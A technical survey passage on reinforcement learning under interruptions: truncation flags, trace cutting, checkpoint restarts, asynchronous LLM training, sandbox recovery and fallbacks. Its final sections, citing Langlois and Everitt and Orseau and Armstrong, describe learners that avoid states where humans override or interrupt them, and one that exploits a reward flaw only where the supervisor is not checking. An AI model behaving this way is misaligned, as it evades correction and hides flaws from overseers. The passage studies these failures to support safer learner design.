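*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field. For years the most popular software for connecting learners to simulated environments, OpenAI Gym, made this distinction hard to draw because it reported the end of an attempt with a single flag called "done". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, versions from 0.26 onwards return two flags. "Terminated" means that the task succeeded or failed, and "truncated" means that an external constraint stopped it.

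Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, keeps the two flags. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with a race in *Gymnasium*. If the race terminates after the last lap, a driver can cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash moments later, but if the finish is a truncation, the driver should approach it as though the race would go on. They define truncation by time, whereas the migration guide's wording also covers a server failure. Under either definition, someone has to set the flag, because the library has no way to distinguish an outage from a failed task.

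Automatic resets can also cause errors. Training programs often run many copies of an environment and restart each one as soon as it stops. In Gymnasium's same-step mode, the observation returned at that point already belongs to the new attempt, and the last observation of the old attempt is stored in a separate field called "final_obs". Code that bootstraps from the returned observation makes the mistake in the last row of the table above. The Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* notes that programmers can ignore "final_obs" if they choose not to bootstrap at truncations and accept the resulting value error.

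In next-step mode, the environment returns the true last observation in the usual place and uses the following step to reset. *The Value of Autoresetting*, a post on the blog pseudo-rnd-thoughts, counts this as one wasted step per boundary, which the programmer must exclude from training. Otherwise the learner would link an action to a reset the action did not cause.

### Cutting the trace

One-step updates pass credit backwards slowly, so many learners also spread each error over earlier actions. A common method is generalized advantage estimation, which computes

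A(t) = δ(t) + γ × λ × A(t+1)

A(t) is the advantage of the action at step t, or how much better it turned out than expected. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back credit passes to earlier steps, and this chain of credit is called the trace. The software works backwards through a stored block of steps, which may hold several attempts one after another.

Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, describes a library for these calculations and sets out a rule for each kind of boundary:

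- At a termination, the next state's value is zero and the trace stops.
- At a truncation, the calling program supplies the value of the state the process had reached, and the trace stops.
- If the block runs out while the attempt is still going, the value of the next state enters the last δ, and the advantage beyond the block is set to zero.

A truncation can still misassign credit when δ is correct, because A(t+1) in the next row belongs to a different attempt. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each step back multiplies the credit by 0.9405. If the first action after a restart has an advantage of 20, an uncut trace adds 18.8 to the last action before the cut and about 10 to the action ten steps earlier, although neither contributed to that advantage. Zehnder sets the multiplier to zero at the boundary, so nothing from later rows reaches earlier actions. The supplied value still counts because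 it is already included in δ.

The rule for the end of a block prevents double counting. In the machine example, a program that put the next state's value of 100 into both δ and A(t+1) would overstate the last action's advantage by 94 points. Zehnder points out that such errors often produce finite, plausible numbers, so tests that look only for invalid numbers don't catch them. He instead checked each routine against a separate, slower calculation.

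Some fast software still doesn't distinguish truncation from termination. The advantage routine in PufferLib 3.0, another training library, takes a single "done" flag and doesn't accept a value estimate for the point where a trajectory is cut. Someone who uses it unmodified for a system with outages therefore can't record a true truncation.

Once the trace is cut, earlier actions can get credit for their effects after the boundary only through the estimated value of the last state. This is usually acceptable for an outage, because the rewards that follow a reset carry little information about the actions that came before it.

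### Discounting by elapsed time

With truncation, the learner never has to ask how long the pause lasted. If it treats the pause as part of one continuous process, it needs a discount for the gap. The standard tool is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. The target becomes

R + γᴸ × V(s′)

where L is the time until the next decision and R is the discounted reward earned in between. The exponential form follows from a consistency requirement, which *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives for robot training. If an extra hour of delay should matter equally however long the wait has already been, the discount for two periods together must be the product of their separate discounts. Only an exponential satisfies this for continuous discounts. A factor of 0.99 per minute is therefore 0.547 per hour and 0.027 over six hours. If the software counts the six-hour pause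 as one step, the factor is 0.99.

Suppose the machine stops for six hours and resumes in a state worth 100. If the learner counts the pause as one step, the target is 100 and the error is zero. If it discounts by elapsed time, the target is about 3.7 and the error is −96.3, nearly as large as if it had wrongly treated the pause as the end of the episode.

A pause should count as its full elapsed time if the action caused it and the lost hours matter. A delivery robot that drives into a wall and waits six hours for rescue has lost six hours of deliveries, and that loss should be assigned to the action that put it there. The pause should count as one step if the process itself stood still, as when someone suspends a simulation overnight and resumes it from the same position, because nothing is lost.

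Neither calculation works if the machine kept running and only its log failed. The missing rewards are worth about 96.3 in total, and the elapsed-time target is too low by that amount. Discounting by elapsed time while recording the missing rewards as zeros would make the last action's estimated value too low because of a logging failure.

A power failure can cause real losses that no action could have prevented. Using elapsed time accurately includes those losses, but attributes them to an action that didn't cause them. It may therefore be right for forecasting the machine's income, but truncation seems better for comparing its actions.

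*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) tested these choices where the action does cause the pause, by training a one-tenth-scale racing car that crashes, recovers under a fixed controller and drives on. In one simulated test, recovery took an average of 38 control steps, or about two seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash should therefore remove about a third of the future value, on top of an explicit penalty. Treating the crash as the end of the episode removes all of it. Such false endings distort short interruptions most, because the true loss is smaller when recovery is faster.

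They compared the treatments on three simulated courses, with five training runs each. Some versions also used reward centering, which subtracts the average reward from every reward to keep values from growing large. The table gives the average return in tests that stopped at the first crash or after 500 steps.

| Treatment of a crash | Lab track | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
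| Ending | 52.9 | 136.3 | 161.9 |
| Ending, with centering | 18.2 | 110.7 | 118.9 |
| One ordinary step | 11.1 | 84.5 | 52.7 |
| Elapsed time | 47.4 | 130.6 | 83.9 |
| Elapsed time, with centering | 139.7 | 234.8 | 220.7 |

Counting recovery as a single step penalized crashes too little, and the car crashed in every test. Combining elapsed time with centering worked best. Elapsed time alone did no better than false endings on any course, so the experiment does not support using it alone. With another learning algorithm, the full method helped on two courses and hurt on the third. On the real lab track, the car averaged 2.00 metres per second with the full method and 1.36 with false endings, based on a single training run of each.

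Long pauses may need more care than the formula suggests. When Honda and colleagues stretched the recovery to 640 steps, the learned values still kept 31% of the value after the crash, while the formula leaves less than 0.2%. The networks in this test were small, but the result shows that a correct target does not guarantee a correct estimate.

Other fields have no settled practice. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes both ways of discounting between lift decisions and finds little theory for choosing between them. In medicine, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) warns against forcing irregular treatment decisions into a fixed schedule, because the resulting policy may suit only that schedule.

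Some learners maximize the average reward per unit of time instead of discounting. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) develops this approach for decisions of varying length. Designers must still choose whether to include pauses in the time that the total reward is divided by. A machine that earns 1 a minute while running but is idle for six hours a day averages 0.75 a minute if the pause counts and 1 if it does not.

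### When operators change the state

An environment jump can mislead a learner even when the record has no gap. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.4 a minute on a weak battery, giving that state a value of 40, and 1 a minute on a fresh battery, giving that state a value of 100. A technician swaps the battery just as the robot turns left. The temporal-difference error is 0.4 + 99 − 40 = 59.4, where 99 is the discounted value of the fresh-battery state, and the learner credits this error to turning left. With the trace settings above, it also credits 55.9 to the action before the turn.

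The simplest correction is to treat the swap as a truncation. The learner bootstraps from the weak-battery state, which makes the error zero, and cuts the trace so that later deliveries are not credited to the turn either. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) uses this approach in simulations. At each training step, the program returns the learner to its starting position with a fixed probability, regardless of its state or action, and makes no value update for the jump. For learners that store values in a table, this leaves the best policy unchanged.

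Cutting out the jumps works less well if they depend on the robot's behaviour. If the technician comes whenever the battery runs low, a learner that cuts out every swap will value a low battery as though nobody ever came. It might then send the robot on a long trip to a charger when the technician was already coming.

If the cause is known in advance, the operator can add it to the state. With a countdown to a scheduled swap, the learner's estimate climbs as the swap approaches. One minute before, it should be 0.4 + 99 = 99.4, which leaves no prediction error at the swap. Pardo and colleagues handled time limits the same way, by giving learners the time remaining. In one of their puzzles, a jump earns 1 point but leads to a trap where the learner loses 1 point per step. A learner given the time remaining can wait and jump at the last moment, but without that information its best policy is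 never to jump.

The countdown has to match when the task really ends. When the simulated hopper received the time remaining as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance. This is sensible if the task ends there, but harmful if the robot has to carry on. A countdown also doesn't help with an unannounced failure. A warning flag that appears with the failure comes too late to change the value estimate made one step earlier, so the learning update still attributes the failure to the last action.

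The remaining option is to let the learner treat jumps as part of its environment. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots this way, recording each reset as an ordinary transition with a 10-point penalty. On a humanoid robot, one algorithm earned 8.01 points per step and needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps. When they trained it to ignore everything after a reset, it earned 6.16 points per step and needed 1.4 resets. The first policy fell far more often because the penalty for falling was small compared with what it gained by moving aggressively.

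If a person has to pick the robot up each time, 164 falls may be far too many. In a follow-up, raising the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100 cut the number of resets from about 215 to 2.2 and hardly changed the reward apart from that penalty. An operator who lets a learner rely on manual resets should therefore account for the time they take in the reward.

Treating a jump as ordinary can also be harmless if it is frequent and truly random. With probability p of a reset to the starting state at each step, the average target is

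r + γ × [(1 − p) × V(s′) + p × V(start)]

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't change their ranking. A nonzero p also reduces the weight on the normal future, from 0.99 to 0.989 if p is 0.001. Wan and colleagues found that random resets often improved learning substantially, because they freed robots that were stuck and kept others near familiar states. Their comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of resets because it uses the best of three reset rates.

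But the formula describes an average over many jumps. A deployed robot might get only one unplanned battery swap in a month, and then nothing cancels the 59.4 points the robot credited to turning left. Cutting the trace is safer for rare jumps with an outside cause. Learning the jump makes more sense when it happens often and the robot's own behaviour helps cause it.

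## Restarts: lost updates, changed policies and mismatched state

When a technician swaps a robot's battery, the environment jumps but the learner stays the same. A restart can change the learner too, because parts of the reloaded checkpoint may be hours old or missing.

### What a restart can lose

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that restoring a failed learner requires its training state and its position in the data as well as its policy. An agent interrupted in the middle of a task also needs its memory and environment restored.

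| Part | What can go wrong | Credit error |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The learner goes back to an older policy | It loses what recent rewards taught it, and later results may count for or against the wrong version |
| Optimizer state | The running averages behind each update start from zero | The first rewards after the restart have too much influence |
| Replay data | Stored experience disappears | The learner judges actions only by conditions since the restart |
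| Pending rewards | The list of actions still awaiting a reward disappears | Actions that pay slowly seem to earn nothing |
| Agent memory | The agent no longer has what it saw earlier in the task | The last action takes the blame for a gap in memory |
| Environment state | The surroundings and the agent's record of them come from different moments | Actions get credit or blame for effects they did not have |

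The optimizer is the part of the software that turns data into parameter changes. Adam, a very common one, averages the changes computed from recent batches of data. When those changes point in different directions, they partly cancel and Adam takes a small step. If a restart wipes these averages, nothing offsets the first batch and Adam takes a full-sized step in that batch's direction, which is especially bad if a backlog arrives at that moment.

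Losing pending rewards favours actions that are rewarded quickly. Suppose a site restarts once a day at a random time and records a zero for every reward still outstanding. An action rewarded after one minute loses 1 reward in 1,440, while one rewarded after an hour loses 1 in 24, so the slower action's rewards have to be about 4% larger on average for the two to look equally good.

The saved parts also have to match. If the parameters date from 2 pm and the position in the data from 3 pm, the learner skips an hour of feedback. If the times are reversed, the learner trains on that hour twice, with much the same effect as duplicate clicks.

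### Snapshots at ByteDance and Meta

Monolith, ByteDance's recommendation system, spread its parameters over many machines, called parameter servers. Most of the parameters were embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user or item. Liu and colleagues saved a snapshot of each parameter server used in training only once a day, because copying a model of several terabytes takes a lot of computing resources. A server that failed restarted from its last snapshot and lost up to a day of updates.

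Liu and colleagues justified this with a calculation. Suppose the model occupies 1,000 servers and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One server then fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly across the servers, each failure loses a day's feedback from 15,000 users, or 0.01% of all feedback when averaged over the ten days. The parameters that all users share change slowly, so losing a day's updates to a thousandth of them matters little. The team had expected to need more frequent snapshots and were surprised to see almost no loss of quality.

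Their other experiments make this plausible. On a public advertising dataset, they measured how often each model ranked a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. A model updated every half hour scored 79.80%, and one that learned nothing for two days scored 79.43%. Staleness did far more harm in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18%. But a single failed server makes only a thousandth of the model stale.

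The calculation's assumption that servers fail one at a time is weaker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI's account of training its Beam language model, records several power failures that made every machine unusable. If a power failure took down all of Monolith's training servers, the system could lose a day's feedback from all 15 million users.

Even a single failure leaves a mixture of older and newer embeddings. Monolith copied recently changed embeddings to the servers that handle users' requests about once a minute. After a failure, those servers would presumably keep a user's newer embedding until the user's next click, then receive yesterday's embedding with one update added. Someone who had spent the afternoon skipping football videos might start getting them again, and the cause would not appear in the click log. *LayerCheck* (2026) deliberately creates similar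 mixtures by saving different layers of a language model at different times to reduce copying. It argues that training can recover safely from the combined copy.

Meta's recommenders save their state much more often. In *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with a checkpoint every 30 or 60 minutes. Each checkpoint holds the parameters, the optimizer state and the training progress. After a failure, the job returns to the last checkpoint and retrains on the data since then. This mostly takes extra time, whereas ByteDance's system lost feedback when a server failed. Monolith also kept its training examples in storage, but replaying them for one server would be awkward because each example updates parameters on many servers.

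The best interval between checkpoints depends on how often jobs fail:

wasted time = work lost in failures + number of saves × time each save blocks training

Suppose a 12-hour job fails three times at random moments and each save blocks training for 30 seconds. On average, each failure loses half a save interval of work. Saving and lost work together take about 96 minutes if the job saves every hour, 57 minutes if it saves every 30 minutes, 47 minutes if it saves every 15 minutes, and 80 minutes if it saves every 5 minutes. These totals exclude the harm to users from a late model, which Ding and colleagues give as the reason training time matters.

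During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two training steps, so a trainer failure lost at most two steps of work. The job then discarded the work done since the checkpoint and had the restored policy generate new attempts, so it didn't repeat the lost steps exactly.

### New weights in the middle of an attempt

A policy can also change while an agent is still working. The median rollout (one recorded attempt at a task) took 12 minutes in Beam's training, but about 2% of rollouts took more than an hour. In about a fifth of training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. To avoid making thousands of processors wait for the slowest rollout, Reflection loaded new weights (parameters) into the text-generating machines after every training step and let unfinished rollouts continue. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a similar system that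 pauses each rollout for the update and resumes it from the same point.

One rollout can therefore contain tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, from several policy versions. To learn from them, the trainer uses the importance ratio:

ρ = π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

Here a is the token and h is everything before it. The numerator is the token's probability under the policy being updated. The denominator is the logged probability with which the system chose the token, which is the propensity from the bandit example. The trainer multiplies each token's update by this ratio.

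Suppose an agent has written some code and can either run the tests or keep editing, and each decision is treated as one token. The old policy ran the tests with probability 0.2, and the updated policy would do so with probability 0.3. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for running the tests and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for editing. Running the tests leads to a reward of 1, and editing leads to 0. In 100 attempts under the old policy, about 20 run the tests, so the average reward is about 0.2. Weighting those 20 rewards by 1.5 gives an average of 30/100 = 0.3, which is what the updated policy would earn.

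If the log contains neither the policy version nor the probability, the trainer has to use an assumed value for the denominator. If it uses the current policy's probability, the ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1, and running the tests receives only two-thirds of the weight it should have.

The opposite error happens when a rollout starts under the old policy and the system labels all of it with that version. After the switch, the agent runs the tests with probability 0.3, so the correct ratio is 1, but the trainer divides 0.3 by the old policy's 0.2 and gets 1.5. PPO and related algorithms clip the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping cancels the update for an action that did better than expected but keeps it for one that did worse. The learner would then ignore its successes with testing and weight its failures by 1.5, which is enough to make it run tests less often.

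Some methods use one ratio for a whole answer. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this ratio as the product of the answer's token ratios. If ten tokens each have a false ratio of 1.5 instead of 1, the ratio for the answer is about 58 instead of 1. A timestamp can't replace a missing label for the weights, because machines load new weights at slightly different moments.

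The version alone may not be enough to recover a token's original probability. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores the probability with each token, because the program that generates text and the one that trains the model may already compute slightly different probabilities. Caches make recovery harder. A language model keeps intermediate results for the text so far, and Beam kept using the old ones until the end of the agent's turn. The tokens just after an update therefore came from new weights applied to results from old weights, a combination that no single saved version would reproduce. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy behind a rollout with several versions as "not recoverable".

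The version is still useful for measuring how old the data are. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a trainer that discards rollouts more than one step old and limits the importance ratio to between 0.2 and 5, which reduces noise but introduces some bias. In Beam's records, age varied most between attempts at the same task. The algorithm scores each attempt against the others in its group, so an attempt by an older version can score poorly only because the others ran under a better one. The importance ratio doesn't correct that comparison. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general rule that a trainer must never mix the sampling records of different versions.

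A change in a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 is much larger than usual. The tokens in Beam's training were on average five policy versions old, but their probabilities under the old and current policies typically differed by less than 1%.

Even so, the damage can be large. Zhao and colleagues found that the ratio and the model's uncertainty about the next token both jump at a switch, because the new weights are continuing text the old weights generated. They then trained a model for web research. When the trainer waited for every rollout, the model answered 38.6% of test questions correctly. When it didn't wait, the score fell to 28.9%. A third method, also without waiting, discarded tokens with large ratios where the model had been nearly certain of its next token and kept them where it had been unsure. It scored 37.3%, with training steps 2.6 times as fast as with waiting. Since the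 methods that didn't wait differed only in which tokens they kept, the ratio alone was evidently not enough to decide which to keep. But we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop to 28.9% came from switches within a rollout, because rollouts that finish late are also older when the trainer uses them.

### Starting interrupted attempts again

If a machine generating text fails, the simplest remedy is to restart its unfinished rollouts from the prompt, as Reflection did with Beam. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its language model, calls this approach "mathematically incorrect", because short answers are more likely to finish before the next failure.

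Suppose a policy is equally likely to write an answer that takes 10 minutes or one that takes 60, and failures come at random, once an hour on average. A short answer finishes without interruption 85% of the time, and a long one 37%. If the system restarts every interrupted attempt until one finishes, 70% of the finished answers will be short. The log still records a probability of 0.5 for each kind, so the importance ratio can't correct the excess. With one failure every ten hours, the share of short answers is only 52%. The bias in Beam's training was therefore probably small for typical rollouts but larger for those that ran for six hours.

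DeepSeek's system writes every token to a permanent log as soon as the model produces it. After a failure, a machine reads the log, rebuilds the cache and continues from the last token. Keeping unfinished answers also saves time. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a test in which three of six text-generating machines became unavailable at once. Moving their unfinished answers to the remaining machines, instead of starting them over, cut the resulting delay by 33% when the loss came 100 seconds into a training step and by 76% when it came at 200 seconds. If the receiving machine has newer weights, the move adds another policy change within the rollout.

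### Restoring an agent and its sandbox

A log of tokens is enough to restore an answer to a maths problem, but not the work of an agent that edits files and runs programs in a sandbox, a container isolated from the rest of the system. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the state of an agent's attempt at a task into three parts: the model's context (the text it has written and seen), the files in the sandbox, and the programs running there. All three must come from the same action boundary, a point after one action has finished and before the next begins.

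Suppose an agent fixes a bug at step 8, and the sandbox fails at step 10. If the system restores the full context but returns the files to their state at step 6, the context describes a fix that the files don't contain. The tests fail, and the learner penalizes a correct edit. If the system instead restores the context from step 6 and the files from step 8, the agent may apply the fix a second time. Repeating some commands is harmless, but a command that appends a line to a file will add it twice.

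Belayer pauses the container after an action, copies its files and the memory of its running programs, and marks the checkpoint as ready only when both copies are complete. When possible, it does this while the model is writing its next response, to keep delays short. After a failure, it builds a new container from the last ready checkpoint, reloads the matching context and lets the model choose its next actions. It doesn't repeat the old commands, because their results may depend on things like the time of day. DeepSeek's approach suits the easier case in which the training job stops but the sandbox survives. Commands that have already run aren't run again, because their results are stored in a log.

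A failure can also corrupt an attempt without stopping it. Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error into a coding task, and the error message reached the model as ordinary output. The model chose its next action as if memory were part of the problem and did not find the real bug. A learner that scored this attempt would attribute an infrastructure fault to the model's actions, and might also reward the model in future for focusing on memory unnecessarily.

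Rare faults are more likely to affect a trajectory when the task is long. When Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.5%, the faults affected 8.98% of trajectories and visibly changed the model's validation scores during training. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of a fault, that share would correspond to about 19 steps per trajectory, since 1 − 0.995¹⁹ is about 9%. At 100 steps, the share would be about 39%.

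Belayer greatly reduced the delay from failures compared with starting a new worker from scratch when a text-generating worker failed, or restarting the whole attempt when a container failed.

| Measure | Comparison | Belayer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restart a text-generating worker | Tens of seconds | About 1 second |
| Increase in training-step time after one worker failure | 8.72% | 1.16% |
| Increase in rollout time when containers fail with 1% probability per step | 48.7% | 1.5% |

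Zhou and colleagues tested whether sandboxes were restored correctly by interrupting six-action scripts at 593 arbitrary moments. After recovery, the final files and program memory matched those of an uninterrupted run every time. If the trials were independent, the true error rate is probably below about 0.5%, at least for tasks this simple.

These tests used failures that stop a container outright, which the system can detect. The memory error, however, looked like a normal result, and Belayer can undo such an error only if something first recognises it as a fault. The recovery tests also measured running time and whether state matched, so they don't show how much of the damage to learning Belayer prevents.

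Belayer also relies on the sandbox to block changes to outside systems, but deployed agents are often meant to make such changes. If an agent sends an invoice and then fails, restoring a checkpoint cannot recall the invoice, and an agent restored to the step before sending may send it again.

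## Fallbacks and overrides: when the executed action is not the learner's

In many deployed systems, something else can act in the learner's place. A fallback is an action or procedure specified in advance for when the learner is unavailable, such as showing the most popular article when the recommender's server is down. An override replaces the learner's action while the learner is still running, as when a safety driver takes the wheel. The policy's choice is then the proposed action, and the action taken is the executed action. If the log records only the proposed action, it pairs that action with the outcome of a different one.

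Readers click on the two earlier articles, A and B, 5.8% and 5.0% of the time. Suppose the page waits a tenth of a second for the recommender's choice and shows the day's most popular article, C, if the choice is late. C has a click rate of 9%. The recommender logs its own choice either way. If 10% of its choices of A arrive too late, A's measured click rate is 0.9 × 5.8% + 0.1 × 9% = 6.12%. If 30% of its choices of B arrive too late, B's measured click rate is 0.7 × 5.0% + 0.3 × 9% = 6.2%. B looks better than A because of clicks on C. Logging the article that the page showed removes the error.

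The logged propensity has to describe the executed action too. Suppose the policy shows C to 5% of visitors, while the fallback shows it to everyone. A click on C during the fallback should count once, but an analyst who divides it by the policy's 0.05 counts it 20 times. Even if the log is correct, a fallback that always shows C produces no evidence about A or B.

### A toothbrushing trial with three fallbacks

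Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, whose electric toothbrushes recorded their brushing. Twice a day for 70 days, a contextual bandit decided whether to send each participant a prompt before their usual brushing time. The bandit used Thompson sampling and a single model, which it updated every Sunday morning with data from all participants.

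The trial's funder required the team to register the algorithm in advance, so they wanted to avoid improvised repairs. They specified three fallbacks:

- If a phone did not receive the latest schedule of prompts, it followed the last one it had. This was possible because the service drew up a schedule for 70 days each morning, and not just for the next decision.
- If the service had trouble building a schedule, it decided each prompt with probability 0.5, ignoring both the policy and the participant's recent behaviour.
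- If data for an update were malformed or missing, the service stored the record but did not learn from it.

All three came into use.

| Date | Failure | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Could not read the internal database | 1 | Random prompts |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Learning service down | 23 | Last schedule |
| 17 November 2023 | Could not read the internal database | 1 | Random prompts |
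| 25–30 November 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Store but do not learn |
| 15–16 December 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Store but do not learn |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Learning service down | 24 | Last schedule |
| 21 February 2024 | Could not read the internal database | 5 | Random prompts |

Old schedules covered 94 participant-days, random prompts 7 and excluded records 8. Together that is about 2% of the trial's 5,530 participant-days.

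The old schedules probably did little harm to the choice of prompts. Neither outage included a Sunday, so neither blocked an update. A phone that had fetched its schedule the day before still had the current policy's choices, though they were based on slightly older information about the participant.

Old schedules can do more harm when the log records the wrong one. A phone fetched a new schedule only when its owner opened the app, so its schedule could be out of date even when every server worked. If the server logs today's schedule when the phone actually used yesterday's, the logged action may be unrelated to the prompt the person received, because the service draws each schedule at random. If this happens in 10% of records and a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing, the effect estimated from the log will be only 9 seconds. To prevent this, the log has to record which schedule the phone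 followed and the probabilities used to draw it.

Random prompts help the participant less than the policy's would, but they keep the data usable. If the policy would have sent a useful prompt with probability 0.8, and such a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing, a coin toss loses 3 seconds per decision on average. Suppose people brush for 110 seconds with a prompt and 100 without, but for 10 seconds less in either case on days when the service fails, perhaps because it tends to fail on busy holidays. The log holds 100 ordinary decisions, half of them prompts, and 50 fallback decisions. If the fallback never sends a prompt, the average without a prompt drops to 95 seconds and a prompt seems to add 15. If the fallback tosses a coin, both averages drop by 3.3 seconds and the difference is still 10.

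An analyst who reweights these records needs to divide by the coin's probabilities, not the policy's. In 100 fallback decisions, about 50 are prompts and 50 are not, so dividing by 0.5 gives each group a total weight of about 100. Dividing by the policy's probabilities, 0.8 for a prompt and 0.2 for no prompt, would give the prompts a total weight of about 62.5 and the others about 250.

The third rule is harmless if the failure is unrelated to the participant's behavior. Excluding eight days could hardly change a model trained on all participants. But if the app data went missing mostly for people who had stopped using the app, the model would learn too little about them.

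The fallbacks did not prevent the trial's largest loss. An engineering error caused seven participants' data to be saved incorrectly, which made all of it unusable. The error lost 490 participant-days, more than four times as many as in the table.

Trella and colleagues consider the fallbacks worth the effort because improvised changes would have made the trial harder to replicate. They do not base this view on a measured gain in learning. The bandit did learn something. They simulated the trial 500 times, assuming that prompts had no benefit in a given situation, and compared the estimates with those from the real trial. For people who had brushed poorly and received few prompts, evening prompts looked more useful in the real trial than chance would explain. For a similar group in the mornings, the estimate also rose during the trial, but it rose about as much in the simulations.

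### How different learners respond

A bandit can misjudge a prompt, but a learner that plans ahead can also learn to avoid situations in which someone overrides it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to study this. The standard model, called a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. A modified-action process adds one more element:

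P(a | π, s) = the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the learner's policy is π

Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. Without overrides, the two are the same. If a supervisor replaces a tenth of a car's actions with braking, the empirical policy is nine-tenths virtual policy and one-tenth braking. The probability of an override can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the learner knows the state when it decides, but not whether someone will change its action.

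A learner's response to overrides depends on its target. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of taking action a in state s. Each of these three learners updates the value of the executed action, but they assume different things about the next one:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′

Empirical Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, the next executed action)

Virtual Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, an action drawn from the learner's own policy)

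The targets of Q-learning and virtual Sarsa leave out the chance of a later override. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa's target includes later overrides, so it learns to avoid states in which they happen, but it leaves out the chance that the current action will be overridden. Evolution strategies test many policies and keep those with the highest total reward, which reflects every override, including those that depend on the policy itself.

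An experiment with a supervisor shows all three kinds of behaviour. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in each. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw in that run. The agent loses 3 points for an aborted task. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

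| Learner | Usual choice | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete properly | Exploit | 2.7 |

Each learner converged to the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only in the simulation, where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low reward, because they leave the flaw easy to see.

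Less is known about policy-gradient learners, the kind used for Cursor Tab. Langlois and Everitt tested one on a bandit that tended to execute the actions the policy gave the lowest probability. The learner earned the lowest average reward of the five they tested, and they left a full account of its behaviour to later work.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), proposed a standard for learners that people sometimes need to stop. Their example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers consider the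 outdoor work more important.

An interruption scheme consists of a rule for when to interrupt, a policy the agent follows while interrupted, and a probability θ that the agent obeys the interruption signal. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 lets the agent's own policy approach the one that would be best if there were no further interruptions.

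Standard Sarsa, also called empirical Sarsa, does not meet this requirement. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state world and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, action a gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always taking action a has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in the first state with b has a value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

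Now suppose that interruptions come on half the visits to the second state, and that the agent starts with the correct values for a world without them. In the second state, a is worth 2 and b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The targets for taking a in the first state are then:

| Learner | No interruption | Interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
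| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Since 1.75 is less than 1.8, Sarsa switches to b and avoids the state where people interrupt it. The fix is to draw the next action in the target from the agent's own policy instead of using the executed action. Orseau and Armstrong call this Safe Sarsa, and it is the same as virtual Sarsa.

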